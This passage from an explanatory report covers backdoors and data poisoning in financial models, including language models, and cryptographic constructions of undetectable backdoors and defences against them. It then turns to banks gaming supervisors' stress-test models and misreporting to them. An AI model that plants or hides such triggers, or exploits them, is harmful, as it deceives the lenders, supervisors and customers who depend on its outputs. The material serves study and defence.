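CatBack's success rates on card payments are hard to interpret when the attacker's target is "legitimate", because about 99.8 percent of the payments are already legitimate and the rate apparently includes them. A detector that ignored the trigger and missed one fraud in five would score about 99.86 percent. Most of CatBack's results for this target are between 99.85 and 99.9 percent, so they are not evidence that the trigger gets frauds through. The trigger does work in the other direction. With 1 percent poisoning, it made more than 99 percent of payments look fraudulent, which would help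 a saboteur who wants to flood a bank with false alarms but would not help a thief.

The census results are better evidence about lending. Only about a quarter of the people in the data are high earners, yet with 2 percent of the training data poisoned, the models classified 93 to 99.6 percent of triggered records as high earners. For Tabdoor, an earlier attack that changes only numerical fields, the figure was 2 to 19 percent.

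The attacker did not need to know which model the victim would use. Tajalli and colleagues prepared their trigger on a neural network and then trained XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, on the poisoned data. With 1 percent of the data poisoned, the trigger worked at least 93 percent of the time. With 2 percent poisoned, it worked 97 to 100 percent of the time on models built by Google's commercial AutoML service, which gave no warning. When the attacker could see only a tenth of the data, the success rate fell to between 52 and 83 percent on the small marketing dataset but hardly changed on the three largest datasets.

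The experiments don't test whether anyone could use the trigger in practice. CatBack may change any field, including race in the census data and the abstract components of the card payments, which no customer can set. Someone attacking a lender would have to restrict the search to fields like loan purpose and amount, and the study didn't measure how much that would reduce the success rate.

### Looking for the trigger

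Searching the training data for outliers did little to detect CatBack's poisoned records. Isolation Forest, a common method of finding outliers, caught none of the 520 poisoned census records. Another method, DBSCAN, flagged 94 of them, along with 14,204 clean records.

Defences applied to the finished model worked better, at least sometimes. In fine-pruning, the defender removes up to 90 percent of the neurons in some layers and briefly retrains what remains. On card payments, this cut the attack's success rate for one network to 0.15 percent, about the share of frauds in the data, so the backdoor was effectively gone. On the two smallest datasets, the rate for the same network fell to around 25 percent. For the other network tested, it stayed between 66 and 100 percent. A bank could not rely on fine-pruning, but the paper's summary is too pessimistic in describing it as a failure along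 with all the other defences.

The largest effort to detect backdoors has been TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams built detectors, and testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models, if the inspector has a reference set of similar models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer to find the input change that produces it. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

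Both methods raise false alarms, partly because a model can learn something very like a backdoor without anyone planting it. Such a shortcut is still a real weakness. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A credit model could learn a similar shortcut if, by chance, every boat buyer in its training data had repaid.

Detectors also overfitted to the models they were trained on, and needed a lot of work before they could handle another type of data. TrojAI covered images, language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, so a bank using weight analysis on a credit model would probably have to build its own reference set by training many clean models and many with triggers of its own design.

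Triggers that work only some of the time may be harder to detect. In one round, on models that answer questions about a text, the detectors did almost as well on these triggers. But in a later round on larger language models, four detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly until the testers gave them 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time. Some detectors then did much worse, and the weakest was close to guessing. The sample is small, but the result matters for payment fraud, where an attacker can try many times. At the illustrative prices given earlier, a fraud ring breaks even when 7.5 percent of its payments get through, so it does not need a trigger that always works.

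Reese and colleagues conclude that no one yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model. Existing methods reduce the danger, but the owner cannot be sure that no part of the backdoor is left.

### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under some standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find.

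"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan model. The model uses the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank checks its accuracy on held-out data and is satisfied. Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Snoogle sells this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

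A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no test that runs in a feasible time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. What the trainer needs to achieve this depends on what the inspector can see.

A trainer can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model from an inspector with query access, who can only submit applications and read the answers. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them, and nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. The backdoored model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ. The proof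 assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Collecting triggered applications does not help the inspector make a new one, because each needs its own signature.

This construction needs an application form with enough room for a digital signature. An unforgeable signature takes hundreds of bits, but the last two digits of a loan amount hold fewer than seven. An inspector could try all 100 combinations. A trainer attacking a real lender would need long free-text fields or many features.

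An inspector with the weights might notice the signature check inside the model, because nothing in the construction hides it. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result that covers this inspector, but only for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In one, the first layer consists of cosines with random weights, and training sets only the weights that combine them. A dishonest trainer draws the "random" weights so that adding a secret list of numbers to any application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore the decision. Even with all the weights and the training data, the inspector cannot tell these weights from honest ones without solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible even for quantum computers. The proof for the other network relies on the difficulty of a separate statistical problem.

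The trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheat only in the random number generator. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the cosine version in working code. A practical weakness is that the secret change is the same for every application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key by subtraction.

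The backdoor may not give the holder of its key much of an advantage. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, an attacker without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those the key provides. Their construction avoids this problem and extends to deep networks, provided that the first layer is random and fixed, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. Its key lets the owner change a record substantially while barely changing the output, which is not the same as being able to get approval on demand.

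This means that a red team can't rule out a trigger by failing to find one. It does not prove that a particular vendor's model has a backdoor, or that boosted trees, which many lenders use, can contain one that is undetectable to an inspector who can read the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes a backdoor whether or not the owner can detect one, much as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2022 theorem. Their example is a tax authority that outsources the screening of tax returns. The dishonest vendor sells tax evaders a small change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street", that makes a false return pass.

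The defence relies on knowing the rough shape of the true pattern. Suppose the log-odds of default are close to a linear function of the features, and the suspect model gives a triggered application −9.0 when it should give −1.0. Instead of using that score, the bank picks two random applications on a straight line with the real one and scores them with the model. If the application two units away scores 0.4 and the one three units away scores 1.1, the score rises by 0.7 per unit. Extending the line back to the real application gives the correct score, 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 = −1.0.

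The attacker controls the triggered application but not the random ones. A backdoor that affected many random applications would also reduce the model's accuracy, which the bank can test. The bank repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, in case a few pairs contain a trigger.

This works in theory for linear patterns and some more complicated ones, including shallow decision trees on yes-or-no features. The linear proof assumes that applications are spread evenly over the possible values, but real incomes and debts bunch together. The basic method also magnifies the model's ordinary errors roughly in proportion to the number of features. The paper shows that when the true answers follow no simple pattern, cleaning a model through queries alone needs about as much data as training a new one. The method is more useful to a lender that bought a model because it had few repayment records,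 since a lender with plenty of its own might do better to fit a simple model from scratch.

Goldwasser and colleagues earlier proposed adding random noise to each application and averaging the model's answers, which reduces the effect of very small triggers. But a trainer who knows how much noise the bank adds can choose a larger trigger.

### Purchased data, supplied models and shared training

A lender that buys repayment records or fraud labels but trains the model itself is in a stronger position than Snoogle's customer, because the seller can affect the model only through the data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned records cannot be secret in the way a signature is. If a given number of labelled examples is enough to teach the victim's model the trigger, the same number will teach it to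 a defender who repeats the training. In experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct the backdoor whenever it worked for the attacker.

But the defender needs correctly marked examples of applications with and without the trigger. A lender might collect these after a wave of suspicious defaults, but it has none when it buys the data. Until it has them, it could train a model without the purchased records and use that model to score them. In the boat example, the model would predict many defaults among the 1,000 invented borrowers because of their poor finances, so their perfect repayment record would stand out. An attacker could avoid this by inventing only borrowers with good finances. But a model trained on the purchased records would then be less likely to learn the trigger, because the borrowers' finances would already explain why they repaid.

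A vendor that supplies a finished model controls the weights, code and random numbers as well as the data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, studied this route of attack for a commercial model that answers questions such as whether to approve a $25,000 transfer. They could not retrain the commercial product, so they corrupted 5 percent of the training records of a small open-source counterpart. The counterpart then gave their chosen answer when the trigger appeared. Even if a vendor is honest, its staff or data suppliers could do the same.

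A bank can partly protect itself against triggers planted by a vendor if it hires the vendor only for computing power. It could specify the training procedure, supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the vendor used both, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. If the bank hires the vendor for its expertise, it has no agreed procedure to check against.

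In federated learning, any one of the participating banks could plant the backdoor. Suppose ten banks train a model together and the central server averages their updates. Nine have no customers who match the trigger, so they leave its weight at zero. If the tenth sends an update of −80 for that weight, the average is −8, the same weight as in the loan example.

The server could cap the size of each update. With a cap of 5, the dishonest bank can move the weight by at most 0.5 per round and needs at least 16 rounds to reach −8, but training on the other banks' data would do little to reverse this. Taking the median of the updates would keep the weight at zero. However, it would also discard a real fraud pattern that only one bank had seen, and sharing such patterns is a major reason for banks to train a model together.

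Tajalli and colleagues mention an older attack, DBA, whose trigger set six fields of a loan dataset above their highest genuine values. A lender that held the poisoned records could catch this trigger with a simple range check, but in federated learning only the bank that made those records holds them.

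## Banks that adjust their portfolios to a supervisor's model

A large bank can improve its stress-test result by selling assets on which the supervisor's model projects heavy losses and buying assets with smaller projected losses. This is evasion, even though the bank reports its new holdings accurately. In the notation used earlier, x is the bank's balance sheet and d is a set of trades.

Banks may legally adjust their portfolios to a supervisor's model, and supervisors even want them to respond to capital requirements by choosing safer assets. Problems arise where the model's estimate of risk differs from the real risk.

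A bank is also much better equipped than a loan applicant or a fraud ring. It chooses what to own, so it can change almost every feature of x. The largest US banks must also run their own stress tests on the same scenarios, according to the Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal to publish its models, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*. They therefore already have the staff, the data and a working surrogate model.

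### A two-asset example

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, some to large companies and some secured by warehouses. The supervisor's formula projects that a severe recession would cause losses of 6 percent on the company loans and 3 percent on the warehouse loans. The company figure is right, but the warehouse loans would actually lose 9 percent. The formula may underestimate that loss because the historical data contain no slump in warehouse prices.

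A US bank's stress capital buffer is the fall in its capital ratio during the test plus a year's planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5 percent. It comes on top of the 4.5 percent minimum. For simplicity, the table leaves out dividends and income and counts each dollar of loans as a dollar of risk-weighted assets.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Company loans | $80 billion | $30 billion |
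| Warehouse loans | $20 billion | $70 billion |
| Loss projected by the formula | $5.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Actual loss in such a recession | $6.6 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Capital the bank must hold | $9.9 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Capital left, according to the formula | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Capital actually left | $3.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

On the supervisor's figures, the bank ends the recession with exactly the minimum in both cases, but the shift actually leaves it close to insolvency.

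If the bank moves a share k of its portfolio from asset A to asset B, the projected loss changes by k × (m_B − m_A), where m is the formula's loss rate. The actual loss changes by k × (t_B − t_A), where t is the true loss rate. Here k is 0.5, so the projected loss falls by 1.5 percentage points and the actual loss rises by 1.5.

The formula projects a loss of $3.9 billion after the shift whatever the true loss rate on warehouse loans, so the supervisor cannot tell from the formula alone whether the bank is gaming it. If the loans were less dangerous, with a true loss rate of 6 percent, the actual loss would stay at $6 billion after the shift, but the bank would hold less capital against it and would have $2.4 billion left instead of $3.9 billion. If the true rate were 3 percent, the formula would be right and the shift would have made the bank safer.

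The shift is profitable. If shareholders' money costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, holding $1.5 billion less capital saves $75 million a year. If other lenders know that warehouses are risky, borrowers will also pay more for these loans. One extra percentage point of interest on $50 billion brings in another $500 million a year.

A bank can also make the shift for a few days around the reporting date and then reverse it, which bankers call window dressing. This works better with securities and derivatives, which trade quickly, than with loans. If trading $50 billion costs 0.05 percent each way, the round trip costs $50 million and saves $75 million. At 0.1 percent each way, it costs $100 million, which is more than it saves, so the bank would do better not to make the shift.

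### Gaming a model that was still secret

US banks gamed the stress test before they knew its formulas. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and its former vice chair for supervision, gives the example of "macro hedges" in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Some banks bought these hedges in the late 2010s. Many were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

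These hedges gave banks little real protection. Suppose a bank pays $5 million for a three-month contract that would pay $1 billion if share prices halved. If prices have already fallen by 25 percent when the contract expires, a new one might cost $150 million, and the bank may have to give up the hedge just before needing it. Barr adds that supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. He names no banks, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the hedging served another purpose.

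According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Federal Reserve gave banks only a broad description of its stress-test models until 2018. From 2019 it published more about certain equations and key variables, and showed how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios.

The banks could use a macro hedge without knowing the model's equations. They knew that the test would feature a deep recession, and any sensible loss model will project lower losses for a bank holding a contract that pays out in one. A bank would need to know that the formula's loss rate for warehouse loans was unusually low to find the opportunity in the example. Keeping the models secret mainly protects against this more precise kind of gaming.

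Keeping the model secret protects it only partly, because a bank can compare its own projected losses with changes in its portfolio, much as a fraudster learns from which payments pass. But the bank gets only one set of results a year, and many of its assets change at once, so it has to guess how the model treats each one. If the supervisor publishes the model, the bank has the exact coefficients.

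### When a supervisor should keep its model secret

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, built a mathematical model of a regulator who tests a bank. In the model, the bank games the test if the regulator reveals how it works. Keeping the test secret also has a drawback, because a bank that is afraid of failing it may avoid investments that would benefit society.

Keeping a supervisor's model secret can deter sound lending. Suppose a bank could earn $30 million from sound loans to small firms. It thinks there is an even chance that the model treats such loans harshly, in which case it would fail the test and lose $50 million through cancelled dividends and an emergency share sale. Its expected gain is 0.5 × $30 million − 0.5 × $50 million = −$10 million, so it doesn't lend.

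The regulator could tell the bank that the model treats these loans leniently, but the bank would then make such loans even if they were unsound. It could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failure falls to 30 percent, the expected gain becomes 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = $6 million, and the bank lends. However, an easier test also passes some banks that have too little capital.

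Leitner and Williams show that an easier test can solve the problem of underinvestment, but that some disclosure may still be best if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a capital shortfall does society little harm. A bank with a high appetite for risk may make a risky investment whether or not it knows the model, so secrecy does little to restrain it. And if a capital shortfall does little harm, gaming the model does little harm either.

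A regulator can also disclose only some information about its model. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, an earlier version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2020) found that under some conditions the best policy is a simple cutoff rule. A regulator might, for instance, reveal only whether its loss rate for an asset is above or below a cutoff. The bank in the lending example would learn that small-firm loans are on the safe side of the cutoff, but not which assets on that side have risks that the model underestimates most.

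The theory doesn't settle whether the Federal Reserve should publish its model, because nobody has measured how much sound lending banks give up for fear of the test, or how much more they would game it if the model were public. One condition that favours disclosure is that a capital shortfall would do limited harm. That looks doubtful for the largest banks, where a shortfall can do enormous harm, as it did in 2008.

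### Whether an AI supervisor would be easier to game

The Federal Reserve's models are mostly statistical formulas. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* that if authorities handed more of this work to AI, banks could find an AI supervisor easier to game than human staff. The argument has three main premises, and the evidence for them is mixed.

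A supervisor is predictable if it follows a fixed rule that banks know or can work out. Some expect an AI supervisor to be predictable because it pursues a fixed objective consistently, but a regression with published coefficients does the same, and is more predictable than a complicated machine-learning model that the authority keeps secret and often retrains. Frequent retraining also means that the model keeps learning from data the banks supply, which they could poison.

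They also point out that a bank has to find only one weakness, while the supervisor has to watch the whole financial system. The example supports this premise, since the formula was exactly right about company loans and the bank still gamed it through warehouses. The Federal Reserve's test combines 21 component models, which gives a bank many places to look for a weakness. However, the bank must be able to buy enough of the underrated asset to matter, and a $50 billion shift is hard to hide from a supervisor who compares quarterly reports.

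The remaining premise is that human supervisors are harder to game because they can use judgement and respond in ways a bank doesn't expect. The end of the macro hedges supports this, though Barr's account suggests it took supervisors some time. Europe's stress tests are evidence against it, because human supervisors there question each bank's projections, yet the results still show signs of gaming.

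An AI supervisor could in principle imitate human unpredictability by making some choices at random, such as the date on which it tests a portfolio. A random loss rate would be much harder to defend, because two identical banks could then face different capital requirements. No large authority has yet let an AI system set banks' capital requirements, so the claim that such a system would be easier to game than human supervisors is still a forecast.

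### European banks' changes to their stress-test models

In European stress tests, unlike the American one, each bank uses its own models to project its losses over three years. The European Banking Authority (EBA) releases the scenarios and sets the general method. A bank can therefore lower its projected losses by changing its models, without changing its portfolio. According to *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018), supervisors scrutinise the projections and compare them with their own benchmarks.

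Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared banks' projected credit losses in the 2014 and 2016 tests. They divided the change for each bank into three parts:

change in projected loss = effect of the new scenario + effect of a riskier or safer portfolio + effect of changes to the model.

Suppose a bank's portfolio was equally risky in 2014 and 2016, and the bank projected losses of 4.0 percent of its loans in 2014 and 4.2 percent in 2016. If its 2014 model would have projected 5.0 percent under the 2016 scenario, the new scenario added 1.0 percentage point and the changes to the model removed 0.8.

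Model changes reduced projected losses the most at the banks that the new scenarios would have hit hardest. As a result, projected losses changed much less between the two tests than the scenarios implied. The model changes were larger at banks that relied more on internal ratings, where a bank estimates its own borrowers' risk of default. They also explained differences in how financial markets reacted to each bank's results.

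*Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away* (Kok, 2018), a personal response by a member of the European Central Bank's staff, frames the study's question as whether banks "game" the test. The pattern looks like gaming, but it has other possible explanations. A bank may have learned from the 2014 test that its model exaggerated losses in certain recessions, and corrected it. Supervisors could also have pushed banks towards more typical projections by questioning unusually high or low ones.

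Estimation error is another problem. The researchers had to estimate the old models from published results, and any error in the estimated effect of the scenario causes an equal and opposite error in the estimated effect of model changes. If the bank's 2014 model would actually have projected 4.6 percent, the scenario added only 0.6 percentage points and the model changes removed only 0.4. Such errors would make the hardest-hit banks appear to have changed their models most, even if no bank had gamed anything.

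The study is therefore good evidence that model changes smoothed the results, but weaker evidence of the motive for those changes. An earlier study found the 2011 and 2014 tests informative and unbiased, according to the slides for *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018). Comparing the projections with banks' losses in a real recession would test motive more clearly, but the scenarios in these tests never happened.

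### Internal capital models in Germany

The risk estimates behind ordinary capital requirements can be checked against actual defaults. Before Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank's capital requirement for a loan to a company didn't depend on how risky the company was. Under the new rules, a bank with its supervisor's approval could use its own model to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement.

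Slightly underestimating the probability of default can considerably reduce a bank's capital requirement. For example, a bank might hold €10 billion of corporate loans, with the standard assumptions of a 2.5-year maturity and a 45 percent loss on each default. If the bank estimates the yearly probability of default at 1 percent, the formula gives an average risk weight of about 92 percent, and an 8 percent capital requirement comes to about €740 million. At 1.5 percent the bank would need about €845 million, and at 2 percent about €920 million.

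Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used data on individual German loans to study how banks responded. Banks moved to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the internal models with loans still under the old rules. In a 2016 version, Behn and colleagues report that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rates, which is the gap between 1 percent and 1.5 or 2 percent in the calculation above. Loans made under the internal models also defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, but had significantly lower risk weights.

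Two findings make it less likely that the low estimates were only honest mistakes. A model built on data from good years would underestimate defaults in the financial crisis at every bank, whatever the bank's motives, but the underestimates were larger at banks that had more to gain from them. A 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also found that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the internal models. The loan officers who set the rates apparently knew that these loans were riskier than the bank's figures for its supervisor indicated.

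Neither finding is conclusive. The banks with the most to gain may also have had weaker risk departments, and interest rates depend on competition as well as risk. But this study separates gaming from poor modelling much better than the European one, because it compares estimates with actual defaults and has a separate measure of what the banks believed.

Behn and colleagues (2022) add that large banks gained from the new rules at the expense of smaller ones. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) review the wider research in *Model-Based Capital Regulation* and find that more distance between banks and supervisors limits how far banks can exploit their freedom over models. They favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of total assets regardless of risk.

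In the two-asset example, a leverage ratio of 9 percent would have required $9 billion of capital before and after the shift, so the bank could have reduced its capital by $0.9 billion instead of $1.5 billion. But a bank that faced only a leverage ratio would have a reason to buy warehouse loans, since they pay more interest than safe loans and require no more capital. A leverage ratio therefore works better as a floor under a risk-based requirement than as a replacement for it.

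### The Federal Reserve's decision to publish its models

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve over its use of the stress test to set capital buffers. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models made the results volatile. The Federal Reserve had already decided to open the models to public comment, partly because it expected the suit, and its Board issued the proposal on 24 October 2025. It published the models' equations, variables and coefficients on its website the same day. It also proposed to ask for comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models, and to respond to comments on a model change before using the changed model.

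The Board gave four main reasons for publication. It would make the test more accountable and credible. Academics, analysts and banks could find errors in the models. Banks could predict their capital requirements better, and might then lend more. Investors could better judge how risky each bank was, and put pressure on those that took too much risk.

The Board expected the models to adapt more slowly under the proposal, because each material change would need a round of comment. It accepted that banks could more easily arrange their holdings to minimise their capital requirements. It also warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the official models and neglect their own. If ten banks each moved $50 billion into warehouse loans, $500 billion would depend on the same mistake, and their attempts to sell the loans in a recession could push losses well above 9 percent. The Board concluded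 that the benefits justified these drawbacks, but did not estimate how much gaming would lower capital.

In a joint letter with five other associations, SIFMA (2026), which represents the US securities industry, argued that the models in effect have the force of law. On this view, a bank that must hold billions of dollars more because of an equation is entitled to see the equation and object to it. Kupiec makes an economic case in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, arguing that secrecy has prevented anyone from independently checking how accurate supervisory models are. Kupiec also uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could lead banks to put money in the wrong places. Banks may therefore avoid good loans because the secret model is wrong about them, as well as because they don't know what it contains, which is the reason Leitner and Williams give.

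Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, set out ten objections to the Federal Reserve's stress-test proposals. He expected banks to move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate, to window-dress their balance sheets and to buy temporary hedges they could not maintain in a real crisis. He also thought the Board was making the test easier. If the Federal Reserve had used its proposed credit, market and operational-risk models in 2024 or 2025, projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, or roughly $115 billion of capital.

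The Board expected changes to its model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates optimistic. Relying on them also raises the separate problem of misleading reports to supervisors. If Barr is right, the Federal Reserve has made the test both easier and more open. In the theory, an easier test already deals with banks' fear of failing, which weakens the argument for disclosure based on that fear.

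When the Board froze the banks' buffers in February 2026, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said waiting would let the Board correct any deficiencies the public found, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Barr voted against the freeze, which he described in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) as an early sign of the stagnation he had predicted. Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026) reported that the large banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any year since 2020. The result could not change any bank's buffer, so it is not evidence of gaming.

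Barr also cast the only vote against the final rules, which the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted on 30 September. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bao (鲍) describes the rules as largely the same as the proposals. The Federal Reserve expects the rules to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging will begin in 2028 so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment.

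### What the safeguards cover

The Federal Reserve proposed to take each bank's balance sheet as of 30 September instead of 31 December, and to publish the draft scenarios only after that date, so that banks could not adjust their portfolios to the scenarios before the test. A bank that learned in October that the next test would include a collapse in office prices would be too late to improve its result by selling its office loans.

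The trade associations wanted to keep the December date. This is reasonable because September figures would be a quarter older, as the Board conceded. But keeping that date would give banks up to three months to react to the draft scenarios. This risk arose in the 2026 test, when the Federal Reserve proposed its scenarios in October 2025 and used December balance sheets. One of its officials acknowledged the problem but thought the freeze on buffers reduced it, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

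The change of date does not stop banks from exploiting the models, which stay much the same from year to year. A bank that read in the published documents that warehouse loans carry a 3 percent loss rate could buy such loans at any time and benefit in every test until the Federal Reserve corrected the rate.

Banks with large trading operations also face the global market shock, a sudden hypothetical change in thousands of market prices. Under the old rules, the Federal Reserve applied the shock to a bank's positions on a date between October and the start of March. The proposal widened this window to a full year. A bank that wanted to be sure of holding a hedge on that date would have to keep it about 2.4 times as long, at roughly 2.4 times the cost.

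According to Bao, the final rules go further by subjecting these banks to two market shocks each year and counting the one that causes the larger loss. Suppose a bank holds a contract that gains $1 billion when the oil price falls and loses $1 billion when it rises. If oil falls in one shock and rises in the other, the contract can no longer improve the result by itself. This is one of the better defences against gaming because it works even if the bank knows every equation in the model, but it covers only trading positions, not ordinary loans.

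Averaging test results over two years reduces the swings in capital requirements but not the reward for gaming. If a bank lowers its projected loss by 1.5 percentage points in one test, its buffer falls by 0.75 points for two years instead of 1.5 points for one, so the total benefit is the same.

### Finding errors and exploiting them

When a supervisor publishes its model, anyone can look for mistakes, but banks have little reason to report the ones that benefit them. A bank will write to the Federal Reserve if the formula overstates the risk of its company loans, but if the formula understates the risk of warehouses, the bank gains by staying quiet and increasing its exposure to them. Barr calls this a one-way ratchet, because each round of comments can lower capital requirements and few rounds will raise them.

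Correcting errors can make a model worse if people report mostly one kind. Suppose a model contains ten errors that each raise a bank's projected loss by 0.1 percentage points and ten that each lower it by the same amount, so the errors cancel out. Banks report eight of the errors that raise the loss, and academics report two of those that lower it. After the authority corrects these ten, the model has half as many errors but underestimates the loss by 0.6 percentage points, and the banks know which eight errors still lower it.

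This problem is more serious when fewer outsiders look for errors that favour the banks. Outsiders have less to gain than the banks do, and lack the loan-level data that banks send to the Federal Reserve in confidence. An academic could see that the formula's loss rate for warehouses is 3 percent, but might not have the records to show that it should be 9 percent. Investors who lend to banks have money at stake, but they may prefer to sell a risky bank's bonds quietly.

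Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that comments had led to two provisions of the final rules. But an authority can get useful criticism without publishing everything. The Board's example of helpful feedback is Goldman Sachs's successful appeal in 2024 against its stress-test result, when the full equations were still secret. The appeal also illustrates the ratchet, because the bank had found a reason for the Federal Reserve to require less capital.

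The strongest case is for publishing which variables the models use, what they leave out and how well they would have predicted past losses. Critics need this information most, and it gives a bank only a rough idea of where to move its money. Exact coefficients matter more to a bank that wants to find the asset whose risk the model most understates. The Federal Reserve has now published both kinds of information, and Barr points out that it cannot take the details back unless the models change materially. Even then, the new rules require it to publish the new models before using them.

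Barr's alternative is to stop using the test to set capital requirements. A fixed rule would set the buffer high enough to keep total capital the same, and supervisors would use the test to look for weaknesses. A lower projected loss would then no longer reduce the capital requirement of the bank in the example, so the bank would have little reason to game the test, and the Federal Reserve could keep its models secret and change them quickly. Barr acknowledges that requirements would reflect each bank's risks less closely. A bank with safe loans would hold as much capital as a similar bank with risky ones, unless the Board set an individual requirement.

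The Federal Reserve could measure how much publishing its models leads banks to game them. It could compare the published loss rate for each type of asset with the interest rate that borrowers pay. A high interest rate alongside a low projected loss suggests that lenders see a risk the formula does not capture. If banks in the test bought more of these assets after October 2025, and banks just below the test's $100 billion size threshold did not, gaming would be the most likely explanation. The Federal Reserve already receives the necessary data from the tested banks every month or quarter.

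## False and selective reporting to supervisors

A bank could send its supervisor a false figure or leave out one that would count against it, whereas a bank that games a stress test by trading still reports its holdings accurately. Misreporting is evasion when a finished model uses the report to score the bank. If the authority later trains or re-estimates a model on the same report, the misreporting also poisons that model and can change the results of banks that reported honestly.

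Supervisory models are exposed to false and selective reporting because much of their training data comes from the supervised firms. A model of loan losses needs a history of losses, which the banks record. A model that detects money laundering needs examples of suspicious customers, and the banks choose which customers to report. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) lists firms' returns and internal bank files among supervisors' inputs, along with news stories and earlier reviews. A bank can poison a model without intending to. It may lie only to reduce its own capital requirement, but the false figures stay in the authority's records and may later be used for training.

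### How one false figure reaches other banks

An authority wants to estimate how much banks would lose on hotel loans in a recession, and it has the losses they reported in the last one. Nine banks each held $10 billion of these loans and lost 8 percent. A tenth, much larger bank held $60 billion and also lost 8 percent, but reported 3 percent. It had lent struggling hotels more money to cover their interest and recorded those loans as sound.

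The false return passes the authority's automatic checks when it arrives because the totals add up, they match the bank's ledger (which contains the same error), and 3 percent is a believable loss rate.

To fit its model, the authority divides total reported losses by total loans. It gets $9 billion / $150 billion, or 6 percent, when the true rate was 8 percent. The error in the estimate is

w × e,

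where w is the bank's share of the data and e is the amount by which it understated its loss rate. Here that is 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points. The same lie from one of the smaller banks would have moved the estimate by only a third of a point.

The authority then applies the 6 percent rate to every bank. The large bank's projected loss falls from $4.8 billion to $3.6 billion, and each honest bank's projected loss falls from $800 million to $600 million. Each honest bank can therefore hold $200 million less capital than it should, and it has a reason to lend more to hotels. If the authority also searches the returns for unusual figures, the honest banks' 8 percent looks high against an average of 6 percent, and inspectors may visit the wrong bank.

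### The models that authorities use

The Cambridge survey covered 130 financial authorities. A third were piloting AI and 18 percent were scaling it up, while nearly half were exploring it or hardly using it. For each task, the table gives the share of authorities that had at least a pilot and the share that had fully deployed a tool, excluding authorities to which the task did not apply.

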